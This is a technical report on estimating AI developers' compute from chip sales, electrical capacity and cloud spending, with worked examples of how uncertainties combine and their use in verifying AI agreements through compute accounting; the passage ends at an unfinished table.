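# Error bars when estimating an AI developer's total compute from chips, power and spending

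## What is being estimated and how errors combine

An AI developer's compute is the computing power it can use to train models, run experiments and serve users. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are specialized processors such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so outsiders work from quantities that are easier to observe, such as chip sales, electrical capacity and spending on cloud services. To convert any of these into a chip count, they have to multiply and divide several numbers that nobody outside the company knows exactly.

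One reason to make the estimate is to check it against what a developer says it is doing. Some proposals for governing AI, among them *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cap the size of training runs. A cap is awkward to verify, because a verifier has to establish that something did not happen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an indirect way: a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the data center then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use the name "compute accounting" for this comparison of total compute with declared uses. If the declared uses cover a high enough fraction of the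 total, the developer cannot have done anything large and undeclared on the chips in question. (It could still have done so on chips the verifier does not know about.)

A positive difference, or unexplained compute, is much harder to interpret. It could come from a covert run, meaning here a training run for an autonomous agent that the developer left off its list of workloads. It could also come from idle chips, or from ordinary work that nobody categorized. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and external deployment as separate uses, and identifies sorting compute into such categories as the main practical difficulty. The declared work may also have run less efficiently than the verifier assumed, or the estimate of total compute may be too high.

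### Capacity, chip-hours and operations

People use "compute" for three quantities. Capacity is the number of chips available on a given date. Chip-hours are capacity multiplied by time. Operations, or FLOP, are the arithmetic steps the chips carried out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that a rule limiting how much hardware a customer may have at one moment concerns a rate, while a threshold on training runs concerns an accumulated total. An analyst who has measured either the rate or the total needs more information to calculate the other.

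Confusing capacity with chip-hours easily leads to errors when a fleet is growing. Suppose a developer starts the year with 500,000 chips, adds more at a steady pace and ends with 1.5 million. Its fleet averaged 1 million chips, so it had 1 million chip-years available. Multiplying the December count by twelve months gives 1.5 million chip-years, which is 50% too high even if the count is exact.

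Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia data center GPU. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated speed in dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses their 16-bit speed. Because the conversion uses rated speeds, two fleets with the same number of H100e can do quite different amounts of work, depending on memory, networking and the skill of the engineers.

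### Owned compute and used compute

A list of who owns AI chips does not show how many chips a given developer can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so it does not list either developer's compute under the developer's own name.

Google and Meta, by contrast, own more compute than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's owned fleet at the end of 2025 at about 5 million H100e, but the compute allocated to its laboratory, Google DeepMind, at only 1.58 million. Some of the other chips were not yet running, and the rest served outside cloud customers and Google's other products. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1 million were available to its laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, because the systems that choose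 posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram also run on AI chips. The user of a data center can also change quickly while the owner stays the same. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 GPUs that had until then served SpaceX's own AI laboratory.

It is not always clear which chips to count. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own chips. According to Epoch AI, including or excluding such chips may shift the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%, and the developer may be unable to reassign them to research. That seems a good reason to leave them out when looking for a covert run. By the same reasoning, the 1.58 million figure for DeepMind is not one to rely on, because Google can move its own chips between divisions. A cautious verifier would want an account of everything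 Google has not leased to others.

### Three chains and a last link

The first chain runs from a chip vendor's sales to one customer's working chips:

chips = sales revenue ÷ price per chip × customer's share × share installed

For a laboratory inside a larger company, the analyst also multiplies by the laboratory's share of the company's chips. For DeepMind, Epoch AI started from the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned, counted 69% as installed and running, and assigned 46% of those to DeepMind, which gave 1.58 million.

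Electricity gives a shorter chain:

chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw at peak, excluding cooling and other building loads. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, Epoch AI multiplied about 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100e per megawatt to get 1.19 million H100e. The power figure is not especially trustworthy because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity for its own investors.

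With spending, the result is in chip-hours:

chip-hours = spending ÷ price per chip-hour

Dividing a year's chip-hours by 8,760, the hours in a year, gives the average number of chips. If the spending figure is an annual rate at a particular date, the result is the fleet at that date. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024 and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it got similar central estimates from power (1.74 million H100e) and spending (1.64 million).

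None of this yet says how much computing took place. For that there is a last link:

operations = chip-hours × rated speed × utilization rate × MFU

Here the rated speed is per hour. One H100e running at its rated speed for an hour performs 1,979 trillion × 3,600, or about 7.1 × 10¹⁸, operations. The utilization rate is the share of available chip-hours in which chips are running a job. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic the model requires divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at rated speed in the same time. Suppose a fleet of 1 million H100e is busy 80% of the year at an MFU of 30% (both percentages are invented). The ceiling for the year is 6.2 × 10²⁸ operations, and the actual total is 24% of that (80% × 30%), or 1.5 × 10²⁸.

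Avellar and Grunewald give a version of this formula for cloud providers that replaces the utilization rate with the number of seconds the chips were active. For providers that cannot measure how hard their chips worked, they suggest using billed chip-hours and a default assumption about utilization. That default can be badly wrong because, according to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on workload, hardware and implementation. Epoch AI does not model actual utilization, so its figures describe only capacity.

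A verifier can also run the last link backwards, from declared operations to the chip-hours they should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (rated speed × MFU)

Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a deliberately high MFU here, because a low one would credit the declared work with more hours than it needed, and a developer could hide other work in the surplus. But a high assumption can make some of an honest developer's hours look unexplained. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer achieved 25%, the verifier can account for only five-eighths of the hours the declared work took.

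### Intervals and lognormal distributions

Analysts usually report a central estimate with a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI gets its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, works through the chain of calculations, repeats this many times and sorts the results.

Many of the inputs follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that cannot be negative and whose errors are naturally ratios, such as half or double the estimate. The upper end of the interval is the same multiple of the median as the median is of the lower end, so the median is below the midpoint. For example, Epoch AI gave DeepMind's share of Google's compute in 2024 a lognormal interval from 25% to 75%, which has a median of about 43%.

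These intervals mostly express judgment. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the standard reference on measurement error, comes from JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. It distinguishes uncertainties based on the scatter of repeated observations from those that express a degree of belief, and combines both by the same rules. Analysts can't repeatedly observe Meta's internal allocation, so their uncertainty about it is of the second kind. Epoch AI describes its own interval for that allocation, 33% to 80%, as "pretty rough". The 90% attached to these intervals is best read as the analyst's considered odds.

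### Errors in a product

When the inputs to a product are independent, their relative errors add in quadrature, meaning that the combined relative error is the square root of the sum of their squares. JCGM gives this as an approximation for ordinary relative errors and notes that taking logarithms turns the product into an exact sum. The same rule applies to division, so a 20% uncertainty in a price contributes the same relative error whether the estimate is multiplied or divided by that price.

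In an invented example, vendors have sold 5 million H100e, the developer bought 25% of them, and 80% of its purchases are running, so its running fleet is 1 million H100e. Each of the three factors is uncertain by 20%, meaning that its 90% interval extends from the central value divided by 1.2 to the central value multiplied by 1.2. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182. If the errors are independent, they combine to 0.182 × √3 = 0.316, so the fleet estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.37.

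Suppose all three inputs came from one industry analyst who is consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The errors then move together, so their logarithms add directly to give 3 × 0.182 = 0.547, a factor of 1.2³ = 1.73. Partially correlated errors give a factor between this one and the factor for independent errors.

| How the three errors are related | Combined factor | 90% interval for the fleet |
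| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.37 | 730,000 to 1.37 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 1.56 | 640,000 to 1.56 million |
| Fully correlated | 1.73 | 580,000 to 1.73 million |

The top of the interval is about 1.9 times the bottom if the input errors are independent and 3 times the bottom if they are fully correlated, even though the uncertainty in each input is the same in both cases.

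The quadrature rule works well enough on real estimates to do by hand. In the DeepMind calculation, the 90% intervals are 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e for Google's owned fleet, 55 to 88% for the share in operation and 32 to 67% for DeepMind's part. Treating the three as independent gives roughly 0.99 to 2.52 million H100e, close to the 1.01 to 2.55 million from Epoch AI's simulation. The hand calculation also shows that DeepMind's part contributes nearly two-thirds of the sum of squares. Knowing exactly how many chips Google owns would only reduce the combined error factor from 1.59 to 1.55.

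Errors with a shared cause reinforce each other when they push the estimate in the same direction and offset each other when they push it in opposite directions. For example, if a developer's reported cloud bill includes storage and networking, an analyst might divide it by a price per chip-hour that also includes them. Both numbers are too high as measures of chip rental alone, but the two errors cancel in the division.

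### Random and systematic error

Random errors vary from one measurement to the next, so they partly cancel in a total, but systematic errors push all the measurements the same way and do not cancel. JCGM illustrates this with ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against one standard resistor that is itself uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Adding the ten uncertainties in quadrature gives 0.32 ohms for the total. The correct uncertainty is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors equally.

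Errors in chip counts at different data centers partly cancel in the total only if they are independent. If an analyst counts chips at ten equal sites and makes an independent 10% error at each, the total is typically off by about 3%. If the analyst instead divides every site's power by the same figure for power per chip, and that figure makes each count 10% too high, the total is also 10% too high, and adding more sites does not reduce the error.

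A random error can become a shared one when an estimate is reused. For example, a random error in an estimate of Nvidia's total sales becomes a shared error when an analyst divides that total among customers. Epoch AI warns that the intervals for two companies' Nvidia chips may overlap even though it is implausible that the smaller holding is really the larger, because much of each interval reflects uncertainty about the same total. JCGM's remedy is to enter the common cause into the calculation once, as a separate input, so that the remaining errors in the other inputs are independent.

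That remedy works only if someone has noticed the common cause. An analyst who doesn't ask whether a developer's published gigawatts include cooling will report an interval that omits this uncertainty, and the interval may be narrow and miss the true value.

Compute accounting also involves subtraction, where absolute errors matter. In the earlier hypothetical example of a 1 million H100e fleet with independent errors, suppose the analyst knows for certain that declared work occupies 900,000 H100e. The central estimate of unexplained capacity is then 100,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from about −170,000 to +470,000. A negative value means the estimated fleet is too small even for the declared work.

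## Counting chips from sales and ownership records

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so the count starts from their revenue. Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total, and the rest came from cables, switches and similar equipment. Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales dataset puts hardware at 95 to 99% of compute revenue, so estimating hardware revenue adds very little error.

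Some hardware revenue comes from things other than chips. Nvidia sells part of its output as complete servers, and by one estimate an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the chips alone. Other companies assemble most servers, so the average distortion is probably much smaller. Epoch AI widens its price ranges instead of subtracting the non-chip revenue.

### Price and mix of models

Since most AI chips have no single list price, Epoch AI estimates prices from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders. The evidence has improved since its count of sales up to mid-2024, when it priced the H100 at $20,000 to $40,000, an error factor of 1.41 (the square root of the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom). The current dataset has $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and $33,000 to $42,000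 for the B200, from the next generation, Blackwell. Both ranges have an error factor of about 1.13.

An analyst also has to know which chip models the revenue came from, because they differ in price and speed. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish a breakdown, but its executives sometimes give partial information on earnings calls. For example, they said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Epoch AI uses such remarks to estimate the mix of chips sold each quarter.

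Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate came close to figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China, while Epoch AI's model had 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's total chip count is only 2% too low, but its total computing power is about 7% too low because it undercounts Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e.

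The test is slightly less conclusive because Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI's reconstruction gives $126 billion, which implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Huang may have been rounding.

Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes a longer calculation. Google does not publish a unit count. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders the production. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and roughly 65% of it, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes around 90% of that $13 billion to Google, based on analysts' estimates and the growth of Google's capital spending.

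Epoch AI estimates the price Google pays for each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to an estimate of the manufacturing cost. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so at a 60% gross margin Google pays $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500. The margin could plausibly be from 50% to 65%, and a 65% margin gives a price 43% higher than a 50% margin does. One semiconductor research firm put the price of a v7 at $8,000, against Epoch AI's median of $12,000. If that firm is right, Google got 50% more v7s for the same money, though the v7 was still a minority of TPU production in 2025.

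Estimates based on even less evidence can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million chips, inferred from the size of two data center sites and assumptions about their share of all Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI's model of this kind of evidence has a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which only just includes Amazon's figure.

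### Dividing the chips among buyers

Nvidia says the largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, account for roughly half of its data center revenue, but it does not give each company's share. Their combined share is also partly an estimate, because much of the hardware passes through server makers and Nvidia has to work out who the final customer was.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip owners dataset takes each company's share of Nvidia's revenue from financial analysts and adjusts the shares until they fit Nvidia's disclosures. In Google's case, which is typical, the analysts attributed about 8% of Nvidia's 2024 data center revenue to the company. For 2025, Epoch AI subtracted one percentage point because the most recent analyst estimate was lower, and added two because the disclosures implied that the large cloud companies had gained share. It also raised the hyperscalers'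 chip counts by 3 to 6% because big buyers get discounts. It estimates that Google had 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 0.95 to 1.58 million.

Because the shares have to add up to a disclosed total, overestimating Google's share means underestimating another buyer's. The hyperscalers' combined holding is therefore better known than any one company's. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

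Bookkeeping mistakes add error that the published intervals do not cover. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the owners dataset for a time did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of unlisted owners. This inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%, until Epoch corrected it in April 2026.

### Deployment lag

Vendors book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that this customer may be a server assembler, in which case the chips still have to be built into servers, shipped to a data center and installed. For Google, Epoch AI assumes this takes between half a quarter and two quarters.

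When a fleet is growing quickly, a lag of a few months between buying chips and running them means that a large share of the fleet is not yet running. Google's owned fleet went from 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million a year later, which is about 38% growth per quarter if the growth was steady. With a lag of one quarter, the running fleet is the owned fleet of three months earlier, or 1 ÷ 1.38 = 72% of the current one. A lag of half a quarter gives 85%, and two quarters give 52%. Epoch AI's own figure, which uses the actual timing of purchases, is 69%, with an interval of 55 to 88%. At 69%, Google had about 1.5 million H100e that it had bought but was not yet running.

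There is little evidence on the lag, and most of it comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and publishes unusually detailed figures. In early 2025, CoreWeave reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By the end of the year, it was installing tens of thousands of chips within weeks, and Epoch AI cut its assumed lag for the company from one quarter to 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks. The argument for the cut is partly financial, since chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 or more each and a company therefore has a strong reason not to leave many in storage.

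If Google had brought its chips online as fast as CoreWeave, 88% of them would have been running, and the DeepMind estimate would rise from 1.58 million to about 2 million H100e. However, CoreWeave counts its "weeks" from when a data center is ready, so they exclude any time chips spend waiting for a building or power.

Delays can also affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025 many cloud companies had received racks of GB200s, a Blackwell product, but reportedly could not use them for months because of overheating. An analyst who applied the usual lag to that period would have counted too many running chips at almost every company. Epoch AI argues that a long blockage would eventually show up in sales, because customers would stop ordering chips they could not install. This helps with estimates of past fleets, but less with an estimate of a fleet as of last month.

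Assuming the same delay for every chip can also make the count too low. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a full year and the rest start work almost immediately. At Google's 2025 growth rate, 52% of the chips would be running. An analyst who gave every chip the typical delay of one year would estimate 27%. Using the average delay of eight months would give 42%, still too low because the chips that start almost immediately come disproportionately from the latest and largest deliveries.

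Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its recent findings, reports that the computing power of chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. At that volume, an error of half a quarter in the lag still shifts the running total by about 1 million H100e.

### DeepMind's part of Google's fleet

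The last step is to estimate how much of its running fleet Google gives to DeepMind. Epoch AI assigns half the fleet to Google's cloud business and half to everything else, then estimates DeepMind's share of each half.

The finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but did not make clear whether this meant half of the power, the money or the operations per second. The division into halves is based on that statement, and the later steps in the estimate rest on judgment.

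The cloud half includes the chips that outside customers rent and those that serve most business use of Gemini, DeepMind's family of models. Epoch AI reasons that business use of Gemini probably took less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic sold more to businesses and likely had less than 1 million for serving all its users. The whole cloud half was perhaps 1.6 to 2 million H100e, so DeepMind's share of it was probably under 50%. Epoch AI uses a range of 20 to 60% for that share.

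DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini share the other, internal half of the chips with advertising, search, maps and much else. In 2025, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year and paid more for each unit of computing. From these figures, Epoch AI infers with little confidence that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100e for research alone. It attributes 40 to 80% of the internal half to DeepMind.

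The central values combine into the 46% that Epoch AI applies to the running fleet:

DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

With 4.98 million H100e owned and 69% of them running, this leads to the 1.58 million at the bottom of the table.

| Step | Central value | 90% interval | Error factor | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Nvidia chips (H100e) | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million | 1.29 | Disclosed revenue; estimated prices and customer share |
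| Google's TPUs (H100e) | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million | 1.22 | Disclosed Broadcom revenue; estimated customer share, prices and mix |
| All chips owned (H100e) | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.17 | Sum of the two (medians do not add exactly) |
| Share running | 69% | 55–88% | 1.26 | Judgment, from thin evidence on lags |
| Cloud share of AI compute | 50% | 45–55% | 1.11 | Company statement |
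| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | 1.75 | Judgment |
| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 57% | 40–81% | 1.42 | Judgment |
| DeepMind's share of the running fleet | 46% | 32–67% | 1.45 | Calculated from the three shares above |
| DeepMind's compute (H100e) | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.59 | Final result |

Uncertainty about DeepMind's share of Google's chips accounts for nearly two-thirds of the squared error, as in the earlier hand calculation, and uncertainty about the share of chips running accounts for most of the rest. If Google published DeepMind's share, the error factor would fall from 1.59 to about 1.33, even with no better information about the chips themselves. Analysts work mostly on prices, margins and customer shares, which are not the main sources of error for a laboratory inside a large company.

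The error in the split also depends on the assumed correlation between DeepMind's shares of the two halves. Epoch AI assumes 50%, which seems reasonable because a company that favors its laboratory in one half probably favors it in the other. Drawing the shares independently would reduce the error factor for the combined share from 1.45 to about 1.35.

The central value may be too low. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's computing capacity went to DeepMind training. Training falls outside the cloud half, so it would take up four-fifths of the internal half, leaving one-fifth for consumer products and all other internal uses. If SemiAnalysis is right and DeepMind also had 35% of the cloud half, its total was at least 57% of the running fleet, or close to 2 million H100e. Epoch AI notes that the SemiAnalysis figure is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement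 about the 50–50 division.

A cautious verifier would want a broader count, which adds the whole internal half to DeepMind's part of the cloud half and comes to about 2.3 million H100e. By a hand calculation from the same inputs, its error factor is roughly 1.4, lower than the 1.59 for DeepMind alone. But both intervals are about 1.5 million H100e wide, so the broader count leaves the amount of unexplained compute just as uncertain.

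### Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI

Epoch AI's estimate for Meta has the same structure. Meta owned about 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 460,000 of AMD chips at the end of 2025, or 2.31 million in all (interval 1.87 to 2.84 million). Epoch AI counts 74% of these as running and assigns 52% of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs and the rest to recommendation systems, which gives the lab 892,000 H100e. Rented chips may have added about 91,000 more, though Epoch AI allows a 25% chance that none were yet in use. The lab's estimated total is 996,000 H100e, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

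Uncertainty about the split between the laboratory and the recommendation systems accounts for about 70% of the squared error in the owned part. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this only weakly limits the laboratory's share, because core spending includes things that are not AI. If 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, recommendation systems could have received as little as 30% of the AI money. Commentators guessed in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis assigned about half of the year's additions to the laboratory.

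Known clusters give some indication of how much of a company's compute goes to its AI laboratory. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI compute at the time, and said it would use the cluster for frontier models. That sets a rough minimum for the laboratory's share, but no maximum.

Most of this uncertainty disappears when a laboratory uses nearly all the chips its parent owns. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's AI laboratory was the only user of the company's two large Memphis-area data centers, and SpaceX had published most of the chip counts. Epoch AI's median estimate for the laboratory is 635,000 H100e, with an interval from 587,000 (8% below the median) to 787,000 (24% above).

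For OpenAI, the sales records stop at the cloud companies it rents from, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Nvidia says in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud purchases. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and its power-based estimate for OpenAI, 1.74 million, is about 13% of that. This share is consistent with Nvidia's statement, but "meaningful" could cover a wide range of percentages, so sales records offer only a loose check on the size of OpenAI's fleet.

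### Chips that the records miss

Sales records also don't show who holds a chip after it is resold or smuggled. The main known flow is of Nvidia chips into China, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is slightly more than the whole fleet of SpaceX's laboratory at that date.

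Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false allegations and failed attempts, then raises it to account for undetected cases. The detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80%. This method gives 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million).

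The second method multiplies the number of vendors on the Chinese gray market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors and about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The cumulative estimate is 700,000 H100e (230,000 to 2.3 million).

The combined interval is narrower than either of these because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, and an extreme draw from one is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. The added precision is real only if the two methods' errors are independent. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million, so his estimate does not conflict with the newer one.

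Later evidence supports the view that smuggling is large but doesn't narrow the range much. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the chip mix and prices alleged in the largest indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) counted only chips named explicitly in six months of records, and considers its findings almost certainly too low. Nvidia disputes the scale, calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's.

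Some chips are located where the records list them but are used by someone elsewhere. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. For example, the Singaporean company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two Chinese-owned buyers in California. Their purchases would appear to be American in a list sorted by location.

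Smuggling doesn't change the count much for Google or Meta. Most smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, and Epoch AI assumes that sales attributed to the largest buyers reached them. For a Chinese developer, smuggling could easily be the largest error in the count. It would also matter for any developer that wanted chips outside its known fleet, because ownership records are weakest for small cloud companies.

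Failed and retired chips push the count in the other direction. Epoch AI does not model them, although it expects a chip to last only about three to six years. So far the effect of age is probably small, because older chips were slower and there were far fewer of them. Nvidia's 2022 compute revenue of about $11 billion equals the price of about 900,000 A100s, the main model that year, and an A100 is worth about 0.3 H100e. Scrapping all of them would remove only about 2% of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The omission will matter more from 2027, when the roughly 2.7 million Hopper chips sold in 2024 start to turn three years old.

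## Converting electrical power into chips

A developer that rents its chips barely shows up in sales records, but the electrical capacity of its data centers is sometimes public. OpenAI has published its own, in gigawatts, for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. For other companies, analysts work from permits, leaks and satellite images. To get from power to chips, they take out the power that goes to other things and divide the rest by what one chip needs:

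chips = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ IT overhead ÷ server power per chip

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by its IT power, and the excess over 1 comes mostly from cooling. IT overhead is IT power divided by the power of the AI servers alone, and the excess over 1 comes from network switches, storage and ordinary servers. Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and fans in the same server.

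Suppose a data center has a 100 MW grid connection, a PUE of 1.4 and an IT overhead of 1.14. Its AI servers can draw 62.7 MW, enough for about 49,000 H100s at 1,275 W each or 34,000 GB200s at 1,833 W each. A GB200 has 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100, so the GB200s would amount to about 86,000 H100e. An analyst who knew the power exactly but guessed the wrong chip would misestimate the data center's computing capacity by a factor of nearly 1.8.

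### From the grid connection to IT power

A grid connection is usually larger than the load it serves. Operators typically contract for the highest demand the facility could theoretically reach, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimated the electricity use of 403 sites by assuming that average load was 58% of electrical capacity, with alternatives from 48% to 70%. These percentages are modeling assumptions rather than measurements, and the sample does not separate AI sites from others. Still, an analyst who mistook average load for capacity could easily miss 40% of the chips.

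Published PUE figures are mostly yearly averages. Epoch AI cites 1.09 for Google's data centers in 2025 and 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW in a survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body. Converting capacity to IT power requires the peak PUE, which tends to be somewhat higher because cooling needs more power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1.3 as a typical ratio. Using Google's average of 1.09 where the peak was 1.2 would overestimate IT power by 10%.

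The line between IT and cooling is also a convention. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) points out that fans inside a server count as IT load because they sit behind the server's meter. It also reports that grid planners often can't tell whether "100 MW of IT load" means installed equipment or includes a planned expansion.

Meta's published details of one site show how much a data center's stated power can vary. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 GB200s. It has five buildings with four halls each and three main switchboards per hall, for a total of 60 switchboards of about 3 MW each. Meta used to plan on 2.5 MW of IT load per switchboard, but here it planned on 2.7 MW and left 0.3 MW for cooling. The site is therefore 150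 MW by the old IT figure, 162 MW by the new one, or 180 MW with cooling included. The planned ratio of total to IT power is 3 ÷ 2.7 = 1.11, although cooling briefly exceeded its allowance on some summer days.

### From IT power to chips

Epoch AI bases its server power figures on the most common configurations. An eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. For the GB200, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72, Epoch uses 132 kW per rack, or 1,833 W per chip. Other published ratings are lower. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses 120 kW for a GB200 rack and 135 kW for a rack of the newer GB300, or 1,667 W and 1,875 W per chip. Epoch's GB200 figure is 10% higher than the paper's, and both are ratings rather than measurements.

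The name "GB200" can cause a much larger error. Strictly, it refers to a module with two GPUs, so a 72-GPU rack contains 36 GB200s. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs, and an analyst who assumes they mean modules will double the count. Here, "GB200" means one GPU.

The whole conversion can be checked against Meta's site. Epoch AI's figures imply that each GB200 needs 1,833 × 1.14 = 2,090 W of IT power, so 150 MW would power about 72,000. Meta installed about 83,000, 16% more.

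The main reason is that Meta limits how much power each chip may draw. A GB200 can use 1,200 W, but cutting this to 1,000 W slows it by only about 5%. With a fixed power supply, more chips running slightly slower do more work in total. Meta planned for 960 W per chip and later raised the limit to 1,020 W. It calculated that at the full 1,200 W the site would hold 74,000 chips, which is within about 3% of the number given by Epoch AI's rule.

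Two other differences partly cancel. Meta budgeted 49.2 kW for a rack of 36 chips, or 1,367 W per chip, partly because the components rarely all peak together. Without such discounts, the rack's maximum would be 72.1 kW, or about 2,000 W per chip. But the GPU racks accounted for only 118 of the 150 MW, which makes the IT overhead 1.27 instead of 1.14. Part of the rest powered a network with twice the bandwidth per chip of Nvidia's reference design. Correcting only the server power would give 96,000 chips, and correcting only the overhead would give 64,000, both further from 83,000 than the original estimate of 72,000.

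| Quantity | Central value | Spread | Basis of the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
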